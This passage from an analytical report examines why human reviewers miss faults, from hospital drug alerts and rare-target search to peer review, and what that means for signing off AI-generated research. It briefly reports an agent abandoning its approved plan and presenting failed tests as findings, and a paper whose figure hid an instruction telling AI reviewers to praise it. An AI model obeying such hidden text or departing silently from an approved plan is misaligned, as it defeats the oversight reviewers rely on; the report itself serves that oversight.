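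An experiment could separate fatigue from the expectation that bad requests are rare by randomly varying whether the dangerous command appears after 10 prompts or 60, and whether the tester has already seen several obviously bad requests. Fatigue would lower the refusal rate in the late groups whether or not they had seen bad requests. If the cause is expected rarity, late testers who had kept seeing bad requests should refuse the dangerous command much more often than those who hadn't. About 105 testers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5%, so Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have been more than enough for all four groups.

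## Trials that changed the number or form of alerts

If receiving many poor alerts makes doctors dismiss the good ones too, removing the poor ones should improve how doctors respond to the rest. A hospital can test this by changing only the alerts. This provides better evidence than comparing clinicians who receive different numbers of alerts, as the New York study did, because those clinicians also differ in their patients and their work.

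The acceptance rate can rise after a hospital removes alerts even if doctors aren't paying more attention. For example, doctors might accept 1% of 900 poor alerts and 20% of 100 good ones, or 2.9% overall. If the hospital switches off the poor alerts, the acceptance rate rises to 20%, even though doctors respond to the good ones as they did before. To find out whether attention has improved, researchers have to compare responses before and after the change, either to the same alerts or to a different kind of alert that the hospital left alone.

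### Switching off a class of alerts

In *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019) studied a 400-bed teaching hospital in Baltimore that stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity in January 2014 but kept the severe ones. The share of drug orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. To see which alert a doctor was responding to, the researchers looked at orders that set off only one alert, in the five months before and the five months after the change.

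| Type of alert | Number before | Accepted before | Number after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

Single duplicate alerts became more common because many had previously appeared together with an intermediate interaction alert.

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but the change in the mix of severe and intermediate alerts could explain the whole increase. If doctors had been accepting 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones all along, the average before the change would have been 2.1%. The hospital had also hoped doctors would pay more attention to other types of alert, but they accepted the same share of duplicate alerts as before and a slightly smaller share of allergy alerts.

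This counts against a simple version of alert fatigue, but the test was fairly weak. About one order in six still set off an alert. Every type of alert appeared in the same window, font and colour, and doctors had to click "Details" to learn how severe an interaction was. Doctors who were used to dismissing that window were told only by email that its contents had improved. The researchers also couldn't tell whether doctors who erased an order then entered it again, as many did in Seoul. Earlier attempts to cut alerts had inconsistent findings, according to Knight and colleagues, and two of them found no change in the share of alerts that doctors accepted.

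A hospital can also use patient data to filter alerts. One hospital used recent blood tests to decide which alerts to show for drug combinations that raise potassium. The number of alerts fell from 1,461 to 89 and the acceptance rate rose from 24.4% to 87.6%, so the number of accepted alerts fell from about 356 to about 78. Fewer changed orders may be a good thing if doctors had been changing treatment for patients whose potassium was normal, but we can't tell from the acceptance rate whether they had.

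Many of the Leuven hospital's false alerts came from its seven-day screening rule. For a number of common or important interactions, the hospital replaced the seven days with an interval suited to the drugs. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024) reports that alerts fell from 9.8 to 6.3 per 100 prescriptions, or about 201 fewer a day, and that the software still caught the interactions it should.

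The study counted alerts but not doctors' responses to them, which may not have changed much. At Leuven, pharmacists found that 3.2% of the overridden very severe alerts had called for a change in treatment. If the same share of all alerts in this study had called for one, removing 36% of the alerts, all of them false, would raise that share to about 5%, and a doctor who judged every alert correctly would still override about 95% of the rest.

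### The Dutch intensive-care trial

The best test of alert filtering so far took place in nine Dutch intensive care units in 2018 and 2019. It measured the drugs patients received, so it avoids the problems with counting clicks.

*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan to tailor drug interaction alerts to intensive care. The national database of interactions was written for patients outside hospital, and some of its warnings matter less in intensive care, where staff watch patients continuously and can catch a problem early. A panel of intensive-care doctors and hospital pharmacists therefore reviewed the common interactions, first by questionnaire and then in a meeting. They kept those that doctors should always avoid or that needed more than the usual monitoring. The new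 software gave alerts for these and suppressed those the panel had rejected.

The units switched to the new alerts one at a time, about a month apart, in an order that an independent researcher had drawn at random. This is called a stepped-wedge trial. Five of the units already had interaction alerts, and the researchers thought it would be unethical to remove them to create a control group. Instead, the units still waiting to switch served as controls. Any other nationwide influence on prescribing, such as a drug shortage, would have shown up in those units too.

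The trial included 9,887 patients, who received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before their unit switched and 26.2 afterwards. After adjustment for differences between units and between patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) adds that staff monitored patients better when they couldn't avoid such a combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. The shorter stays are encouraging, since interaction alerts did not significantly reduce harm in Holbrook and colleagues' pooled trials.

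The researchers counted the same list of combinations before and after, so a change in the mix of alerts can't have produced the result. The result is good evidence that a short list of well-chosen alerts works better than what the units had before.

The trial is weaker evidence about fatigue because four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before it began. The new software gave those units more alerts, so any improvement there can't have come from seeing fewer. All nine units also received training and two reports comparing their use of interacting drugs with that of the other units. Doctors may have avoided a dangerous combination because the trainer had just told them about it. Separate results for the five units that went from many alerts to few would come closer to testing the fatigue theory, although doctors in those units also received the training.

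### Ranking alerts and choosing who receives them

Hospitals are often reluctant to switch alerts off, and many rank them by severity instead, with a different colour or wording for each level. Doctors tend to accept more of the alerts ranked as severe, but we would expect this even if the labels had no effect, because severe alerts are more often worth heeding.

Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on different alert designs. They left out studies that had changed a whole alerting system but gave acceptance rates only for the most urgent alerts, because some researchers may have chosen the most favorable figures. In the remaining studies, neither ranking alerts by severity nor adding buttons that let a doctor correct the order from within the alert appeared to raise acceptance. The only change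 that seemed to help was matching alerts to the recipient's role, mostly by sending them to a pharmacist, who contacted the prescriber if necessary.

This finding rests on very few studies. Hussain and colleagues compared designs using the 22 studies that checked patients' charts for a changed prescription. A pop-up interrupted the prescriber in 15 of these, and the alert went to a pharmacist in only four. Those four covered areas such as antibiotic use and doses for patients with kidney disease, where a pharmacist's advice may be especially welcome.

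The reviewers suggest that people take advice better from a colleague who knows how to give it, and that software is bad at working out what is relevant. The second explanation is selection again, because a pharmacist discards the useless alerts and the prescriber hears about only the useful ones, as happened in Leuven.

Patients may well benefit from this arrangement, but someone still has to read every alert. In the San Francisco overdose, the pharmacist clicked past the warning, as the doctor had.

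Comparisons between designs also depend on how researchers measure acceptance. Three of the articles measured it both by clicks within the alert and by later changes in the chart, and the chart method gave rates about twice as high. In one case the rate was 18% by clicks and 47% by charts. A doctor may dismiss an alert but lower the dose an hour later, which only the chart method would count as acceptance. A new design could therefore seem to double acceptance only because its study used charts and the earlier one used clicks.

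### Making alerts harder to override

A hospital can discourage overrides by making them harder, and the mildest way is to ask for a reason. Hussain and colleagues found no sign that this raised acceptance, which is unsurprising given the nonsense doctors typed as reasons in Riyadh and the high override rate in Leuven, where a reason was compulsory. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of the evidence, recommends collecting reasons as feedback for improving the alerts. That could work if doctors answer honestly, but designers can learn little from random letters.

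A hard stop is an alert that blocks the order altogether. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, led a randomised trial of a slightly weaker alert at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, which together greatly increase the risk of bleeding. Penn Medicine quotes Strom as calling the interaction "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter."

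When a doctor in the intervention group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the doctor saw a message that the system couldn't process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the doctor could get around this either by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or by phoning the pharmacist and bypassing the computer. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

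The researchers counted a response as desirable if the doctor didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the intervention group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. This was the largest effect on doctors' behavior of any alert change described here.

The hospitals' ethics board nevertheless stopped the trial after six months, because four patients in the intervention group got a needed drug late. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, some for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four was harmed. The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was so certain to work that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

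The block made doctors give up more orders, both sound and faulty. The trial can't show whether doctors got better at telling them apart, because nobody established which of the 342 flagged orders were justified. Some must have been, since about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason. The four delays are a minimum count of wrongly stopped orders, because a patient who got a slightly worse antibiotic on time wouldn't have been included.

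The ten-minute limit may also have made the block look more effective than it was, if pharmacists in the control group often took longer than that to phone. About a thousand doctors and nurse practitioners in the intervention group saw 194 alerts between them in six months, so most never saw one. If a hospital blocked a hundred drug pairs this way, its doctors might soon learn the quickest way around the blocks.

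It is still fairly unclear whether an alert needs to interrupt at all. All four studies of purely passive alerts in Bell and colleagues' review reported better prescribing, but none was randomised.

### Making rare faults seem more common

Better alerts can't help much if people miss faults because faults are rare. One remedy is to plant extra faults. Many countries require this at airports, where software projects fake guns and explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners learn immediately when they have found a fake, and in the United States those whose monthly score falls too low have to retrain.

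Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, they also saw 50 extra displays, and the computer told them after each one whether it had contained a T. Some students saw the extras in one batch, half of them with a T. For the others, the extras were scattered among the real displays and all contained a T, which raised the overall share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%.

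Both versions helped students find more of the Ts, and false alarms didn't rise significantly. Becker and colleagues conclude that the students got better at the task and didn't just lower their threshold for reporting a T. That may be right, but false alarms started at only about 1%, so a modest drop in the threshold would add roughly one per hundred displays, which is easy to miss.

Three more experiments examined why planting targets works. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter had been planted. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at shapes resembling the planted letter, though they didn't inspect more of the display. The benefit seems to have come more from the impression that such targets were common than from the feedback. So a reviewer who keeps finding planted file-deletion commands may get better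 at spotting deletions without getting better at spotting a leaked password.

Earlier experiments with bursts of common targets had mixed results. In the first, people searching simulated luggage found more of the rare weapons but also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell weapons from harmless items stayed about the same. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that two later studies, one of airport screeners and one of specialists who check for cervical cancer, found that this ability improved. They add that the benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen searches.

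Most other remedies have done worse:

- A second searcher helps less than we might expect, because the two tend to miss the same targets. If each misses 30% and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. If they miss exactly the same ones, the figure stays at 30%. One laboratory study found almost no benefit, while another found that double reading did reduce the effect of rarity.
- Forced slowing can prevent hasty answers in easy searches, but it didn't reduce misses in a difficult one.
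- Filming people while they searched improved detection in general, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare.

Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double reading, which Australian breast screening uses. In their laboratory version of double reading, two people searched each image, and a third settled any disagreement. Real targets appeared in 4% of images. In the alternative, only one person searched each image, and the time saved was spent on extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. The searchers knew about the extra images and their purpose, since a clinic couldn't hide them from its radiologists.

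When fuzzy discs stood in for tumours, the planted images led people to report more real targets and also more false ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was about the same as with double reading. Chen and Howe had hoped to run a large clinical trial next, but decided that the results didn't justify one. Only 13 people searched under both systems, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction. Still, one searcher with planted targets did about as well as two without. This didn't save work, because each person searched the same number of images. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, which used letters instead of discs, people searching with planted targets took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 under double reading.

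An employer could instead choose people who are good at finding rare things. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students and found that a few short tests accounted for more than half of the variation in how well they found rare targets. The most useful test measured how well they found common targets (a correlation of 0.67). This test is also practical because it takes minutes, whereas a test with realistically rare targets can take thousands of images. The correlation would probably be lower for a real job, because the common-target and rare-target tests used the same letters on the same day.

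### Better detection and the cost of filtering

The near-hard stop and the planted targets both led people to stop more of the items they were meant to stop. The near-hard stop did so at least partly by stopping sound orders too, and planted targets sometimes also led people to stop sound items. The Dutch units gave fewer dangerous drug combinations, though filtering may explain only part of the drop. In Baltimore, the recorded acceptance rate improved, but there was no sign that doctors were judging alerts better. Requiring a reason doesn't seem to have changed even the recorded rate.

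Filtering also removes some correct alerts. The share of real problems that doctors stop is the share that the software flags multiplied by the share of those that doctors heed. If doctors heed 46% of correct alerts, as in Seoul, and a filter removes a tenth of the correct ones, they must heed 51% of the remaining correct ones to stop as many problems as before. If it removes half, they must heed 92%.

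Knight and colleagues cite a study of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, which examined the effect of limiting alerts to the drugs most obviously responsible. The remaining alerts would have been correct no more often than before, and they would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk.

In Baltimore, doctors erased 3,249 orders in response to alerts in the five months before the change and 2,884 in the five months after, although they placed slightly more orders in the second period. Nobody checked how many of the 365 lost erasures would have been justified. An overridden alert may still help if it prompts closer monitoring of the patient, and switching the alert off removes that benefit.

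## What this predicts for sign-off of automated research

A laboratory can't filter its AI systems' reports the way the Dutch intensive care units filtered their alerts, because nobody has a list of research findings that are safe to ignore. So the value of a signature on automated research depends mostly on how many reports there are, how often they are wrong, and how long each one takes to check.

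### How much there is to check

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its merged code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity, but somebody still has to review those lines, and the company says human code review has become a bottleneck.

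Claude has also done research with little human direction. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week, and the agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which nobody could have known from the score alone.

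The largest single release so far is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly every manuscript came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. At one working day per manuscript, which is probably optimistic, one expert would need about three years to check them all.

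Even choosing what to read takes time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found even going through the abstracts overwhelming, as they fill about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a computer-checked proof.

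OpenAI handled a later result differently. In late October it announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, an open question about the mathematics behind particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it. At five minutes a page, each physicist would need about 96 hours to read it once. A laboratory can arrange that much reading for one famous problem, but not for 372 groups of results.

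### Errors planted in manuscripts

Reviewers miss faults even when they have little to review. Medical journals have tested this by planting errors in manuscripts and sending them to their usual reviewers, who each had one paper to read and no time limit.

In an experiment reported in 1998, researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal BMJ had already accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. In a later BMJ trial, reviewers found about three of the nine major errors in each paper, and a short training course barely improved this. At an American emergency medicine journal, reviewers missed two-thirds of the ten major errors in a manuscript.

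These detection rates are low for experts who were not rushed, and alert fatigue can't explain them. Some reviewers may have noticed a weakness and thought it too minor to mention, or stopped listing problems once they had enough to reject the paper. Others probably lacked the statistical knowledge to see what was wrong.

However, only about 7% of the emergency medicine reviewers recommended accepting the manuscript. A reviewer can miss most of the errors in a paper and still stop it, because one serious error is enough. If a reviewer has a 25% chance of noticing each error, independently of the rest, the chance of noticing at least one is:

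- 90% for a paper with eight errors
- 44% for a paper with two
- 25% for a paper with one

An AI system may at first produce reports with so many faults that almost any reader would reject them. If it improves until each report has only one fault, the same reader, working just as hard, would approve most of them.

Published papers also contain faults that take little skill to find. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* covers an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited a work that doesn't exist, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. Looking up the titles would have exposed these references, but the papers' authors, reviewers and editors all let them through.

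The audit can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many invented references reviewers removed before publication. The tenfold rise since 2023 also doesn't show that reviewers have become more careless. The same rise would occur if reviewers caught a constant share and journals received ten times as many papers with invented references.

### Two papers reviewed by people who knew the answer

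In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and its own computing budget. An author of each original paper, as the best-informed reviewer available, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

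Both reviewers rejected what they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from ideas much like the original authors'. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called the step from a few unsuccessful signals to a general negative claim "a huge leap". A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways.

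These papers would have passed many of the simpler checks. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents had written scripts that reproduced every result. A signer who checked only that the numbers were real and the code ran would have approved two papers whose conclusions did not follow from their evidence.

The reviewers rejected both faulty papers, but the study included no sound AI-written paper, so it can't show how often they would have rejected one. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study has the same gap for the AI reviewers that the agents consulted. The agents' own review tool raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and Kirgis and colleagues point out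 that it might have rejected any paper.

This kind of review is hard to copy. The human reviewers had spent months on the same questions and grading took days, which is why the study covers only two papers. Someone signing off on automated research has usually delegated the question because they don't have months to spend on it.

Ordinary conference review is much less consistent. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two committees, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

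### Where research differs from alerts and prompts

Faults in AI-written research are probably much more common than dangerous drug orders, at least for now. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics questions, and explained in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after hearing from experts the company thought at least five of its proofs were likely to be right, but it had lost confidence in one it had been sure of. In Anthropic's own records for May 2026, Claude clearly succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude. The rest needed correction or failed.

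OpenAI's October release gives a lower figure of 2.4%. Within a day, the company had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts and revised 14 more, some only to make the wording clearer. The figure is a minimum because nobody had read most of the other manuscripts by then. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain possibly serious errors.

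A high fault rate makes it easier for a reviewer to stay attentive, because someone who finds something wrong every week has a reason to keep looking.

The length and style of the reports can instead push reviewers toward rejection. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, describes a colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". The proof might have been correct. When reports are this hard to follow, reviewers can't tell whether they are rejecting sound work by being too strict or approving faulty work by being too lenient.

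Feedback is also slow and uneven. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes software as an exception among the tasks people give to agents, because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. In long projects with no such check, early mistakes compound. This happened on a small scale in the withdrawn mathematics papers, where one sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Hundreds of mathematicians were looking at that release, but an internal report on how to train a model may have one reader. If its conclusion is wrong, the team may never learn why the next model was slightly worse.

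### What machines can check

A computer can check some research claims, unlike a doctor's judgement about a patient. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, so a reviewer doesn't need to look for sign errors in a proof that Lean has accepted. By late November, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had Lean versions.

But the reviewer does have to check that the Lean proof matches the written one. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, found that the Lean code often assumed stronger limits on how fast certain functions change than the paper did, so Lean's check does not guarantee that the written proof is right. Hansen believes that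 the Lean code does contain a valid solution. OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

A proof checker also can't determine whether a result is new or important. Scientific American reports that the key step in a result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which the company seemed to overlook in its first announcement.

Most AI research consists of experiments, which Lean can't check. Another person or an AI system can rerun them, and Anthropic reports that models now do nearly perfectly on a standard test of reproducing published results from their code and data. Rerunning an experiment would catch an invented number or a broken script, but it would not have caught the problems in the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned.

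AI reviewers can look for a wider range of faults. Anthropic estimates that if Claude had reviewed every code change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, which suggests that AI review can catch faults that human review misses. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms Claude would have raised, and an AI reviewer that flags half of all changes would cause the same alert fatigue as the drug alerts.

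AI reviewers can also be misled in ways that people can't. One published paper had a figure containing an instruction for any AI reviewer to give the paper a good review, written in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The publisher has retracted the paper.

### Twenty hours a week

An example with invented numbers shows what happens as the volume of reports grows. Suppose a laboratory has 20 hours of expert review time a week, and 10% of its reports are faulty. A full review takes an hour and catches 60% of faulty reports, while a three-minute skim catches 10%. With either method, the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the sound reports they look at.

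| | 20 reports, full review | 400 reports, skim all | 400 reports, full review of a random 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Faulty reports caught | 1.2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Faulty reports approved | 0.8 | 36 | 38.8 |
| Approval rate | 92.2% | 97.2% | 99.6% |

The skimming reviewer receives 20 times as many reports and approves 45 times as many faulty ones. They reject faulty reports at a rate only eight percentage points higher than sound ones, which is close to rubber-stamping, yet their approval rate has risen by just five points. A manager who saw only the approval rate might conclude that the agents had improved.

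Reviewing 20 randomly chosen reports in full catches even fewer faulty reports than skimming. It would catch more only if a skim caught less than 3% of faulty reports, which is possible if three minutes is too short to work out what a report claims.

A random sample, unlike skimming, lets the laboratory measure how many reports are faulty. If skimming turns up four faults a week, there might be four faults in total or 400, depending on how many the reviewer misses. With a random sample, the laboratory can divide the share of sampled reports found faulty (6%) by the detection rate (60%) to get the true rate of 10%.

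One week's sample is far too small for this, because the reviewer would find no faults in about 29% of weeks. After ten weeks and 200 full reviews, the laboratory could typically estimate the fault rate to within about five percentage points, giving a range of roughly 5% to 15%. It would also need to confirm that its reviewers catch 60% of faults, which it could do by planting some.

A laboratory that knows which reports matter most can do better than either method. Suppose other projects will build on 20 of the 400 reports, and two of those 20 are faulty. Fully reviewing those 20 would let through an average of 0.8 faulty reports, compared with 1.8 if the reviewer skimmed all 400. The other 380 would get no human review, so putting a reviewer's name on them would be misleading.

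Under the same assumptions, a full review takes 57 minutes longer than a skim and raises the detection rate by 50 percentage points. At a 10% fault rate, it is worth an expert's time if an undetected fault would waste more than 19 hours of work. A month of experiments built on a false result would easily exceed that. If the fault rate fell to 1%, the threshold would be 190 hours.

Better AI systems would reduce the number of faults that get through only if the volume of reports grew more slowly than the fault rate fell. If the fault rate fell to 1% and the laboratory produced 4,000 reports a week, there would still be 40 faulty ones, and the reviewer would have 18 seconds for each report. The remaining faults would probably be harder to recognise, because the obvious kinds would have gone first. Random sampling would also become less useful, since 20 full reviews a week would find a fault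 only about once every two months.

### Predictions that a laboratory could test

If research review works like the other kinds of checking, reviewers who are given more reports per hour should catch a smaller share of planted errors, even though their approval rate barely changes. A laboratory could test this by randomly assigning some reviewers a light load and others a heavy one. About 42 planted errors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 60% to 30%.

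Planting errors distorts reviewers' behaviour less in research sign-off than it does when the danger is rare. If two reports in 20 are already faulty, adding an error to a sound one raises the fault rate from 10% to 15%, which most reviewers wouldn't notice. The planted errors need to be of several kinds, such as a wrong number, a missing control group and a conclusion that goes beyond the data. Someone must also keep a list of them, so that every planted error is removed before anyone uses the reports.

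The results would show how many reports one person can sign off each week. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors at 20 reports a week and 25% at 60, a laboratory that wants to catch half of its errors has to keep each reviewer's load closer to 20. If it has more reports than its reviewers can handle at that rate, it has to add reviewers, produce fewer reports, or release some marked as unreviewed. If the detection rate holds steady as the load grows, there is no reason for such a limit.

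Session length should matter too, but probably less. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and the journal reviewers missed most errors even when they had only one paper to read. We therefore expect reviewers to catch somewhat fewer planted errors in the last report of the day than in the first, and to miss many in both. A laboratory can check this by putting reports in a random order.

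If most misses occur late in the day, the remedy is shorter sessions and a fresh colleague for the last few reports. If they are just as common in the first report, the reviewer probably lacks time, knowledge or information, and breaks won't fix that. Someone who has worked on the question should then sign instead, even if they are less senior than the current signer.

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single steps, which suggests that people might catch a bad research design more easily in a one-page plan than in the finished code. A laboratory could check this by planting the same fault in both, such as a general claim tested only on a tiny hand-picked dataset, and comparing how often reviewers catch it. We expect them to catch it more often in the plan.

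A good plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. One of the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five. Its reviewer would probably have approved the plan, since the ideas resembled those of the original authors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. So we also expect people who have approved a plan to miss later departures from it, perhaps more often than people who never saw it.

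If both predictions hold, the person who owns the research question should sign the plan before the work starts, when it is easy to change. They should be asked to sign off again when the agent drops a hypothesis, changes how it measures success or stops early. A week-long project has a handful of these decisions and thousands of individual commands. Software could find the decisions by comparing the agent's log with the plan, but someone would have to test how many departures from the plan it misses.

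If reviewers rely on machine checks as they may rely on other safeguards, they should miss more mismatches between a claim and its formal proof when the report is labeled "verified". A laboratory could test this by planting the same mismatch in reports with and without the label. If the label makes reviewers less careful, the sign-off form should name what the machine did not check. For a mathematical result, a mathematician would sign that the formal statement means what the paper claims, and leave checking the individual steps to Lean.

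### What a signature is worth when detection is weak

Even a signer who catches few faults can be useful, because a signature also settles who has to answer for the work. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI staff state that a model generated the mathematical arguments, but add that "we take responsibility for their correctness". This gives other mathematicians someone to contact when they find a gap, and someone who is expected to correct or withdraw the paper, although it doesn't make the proofs more likely to be right when they are published.

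An editorial in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* shows how holding named people accountable can work after a check has failed. Retraction Watch found that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references were to articles that don't exist or had the wrong journal or author names. The journal's own editors wrote it, so the people responsible for checking had missed faults in their own work. The publisher asked them to account for the references, wasn't satisfied with their answers and retracted the editorial. It could do this because named people had presented the work as their own.

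Responsibility can also improve detection, because a reviewer whose name is on the report bears more of the consequences of a missed fault and so has more reason to read carefully. The same pressure may lead reviewers to reject more work that is sound, just to be safe.

The argument fails when the signer has no real chance of finding the fault. Someone with 20 hours to review 400 reports has three minutes for each, however much they fear the consequences. Blaming them for the 36 faulty reports they approve each week would protect the person who could change the outcome, whoever decided to produce 400 reports. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly argues that, for agents in general, oversight falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to carry it out.

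In the 400-report laboratory, the reviewer could sign for the 20 reports they read in full, and the research director could sign for the rest as a batch. The director's statement would give the number of reports, the share reviewed, the estimated fault rate and the reviewers' score on planted errors. The director can't vouch for any single report in the batch, but has the authority to cut the number of reports, hire more reviewers or stop other teams from relying on work that nobody has read.
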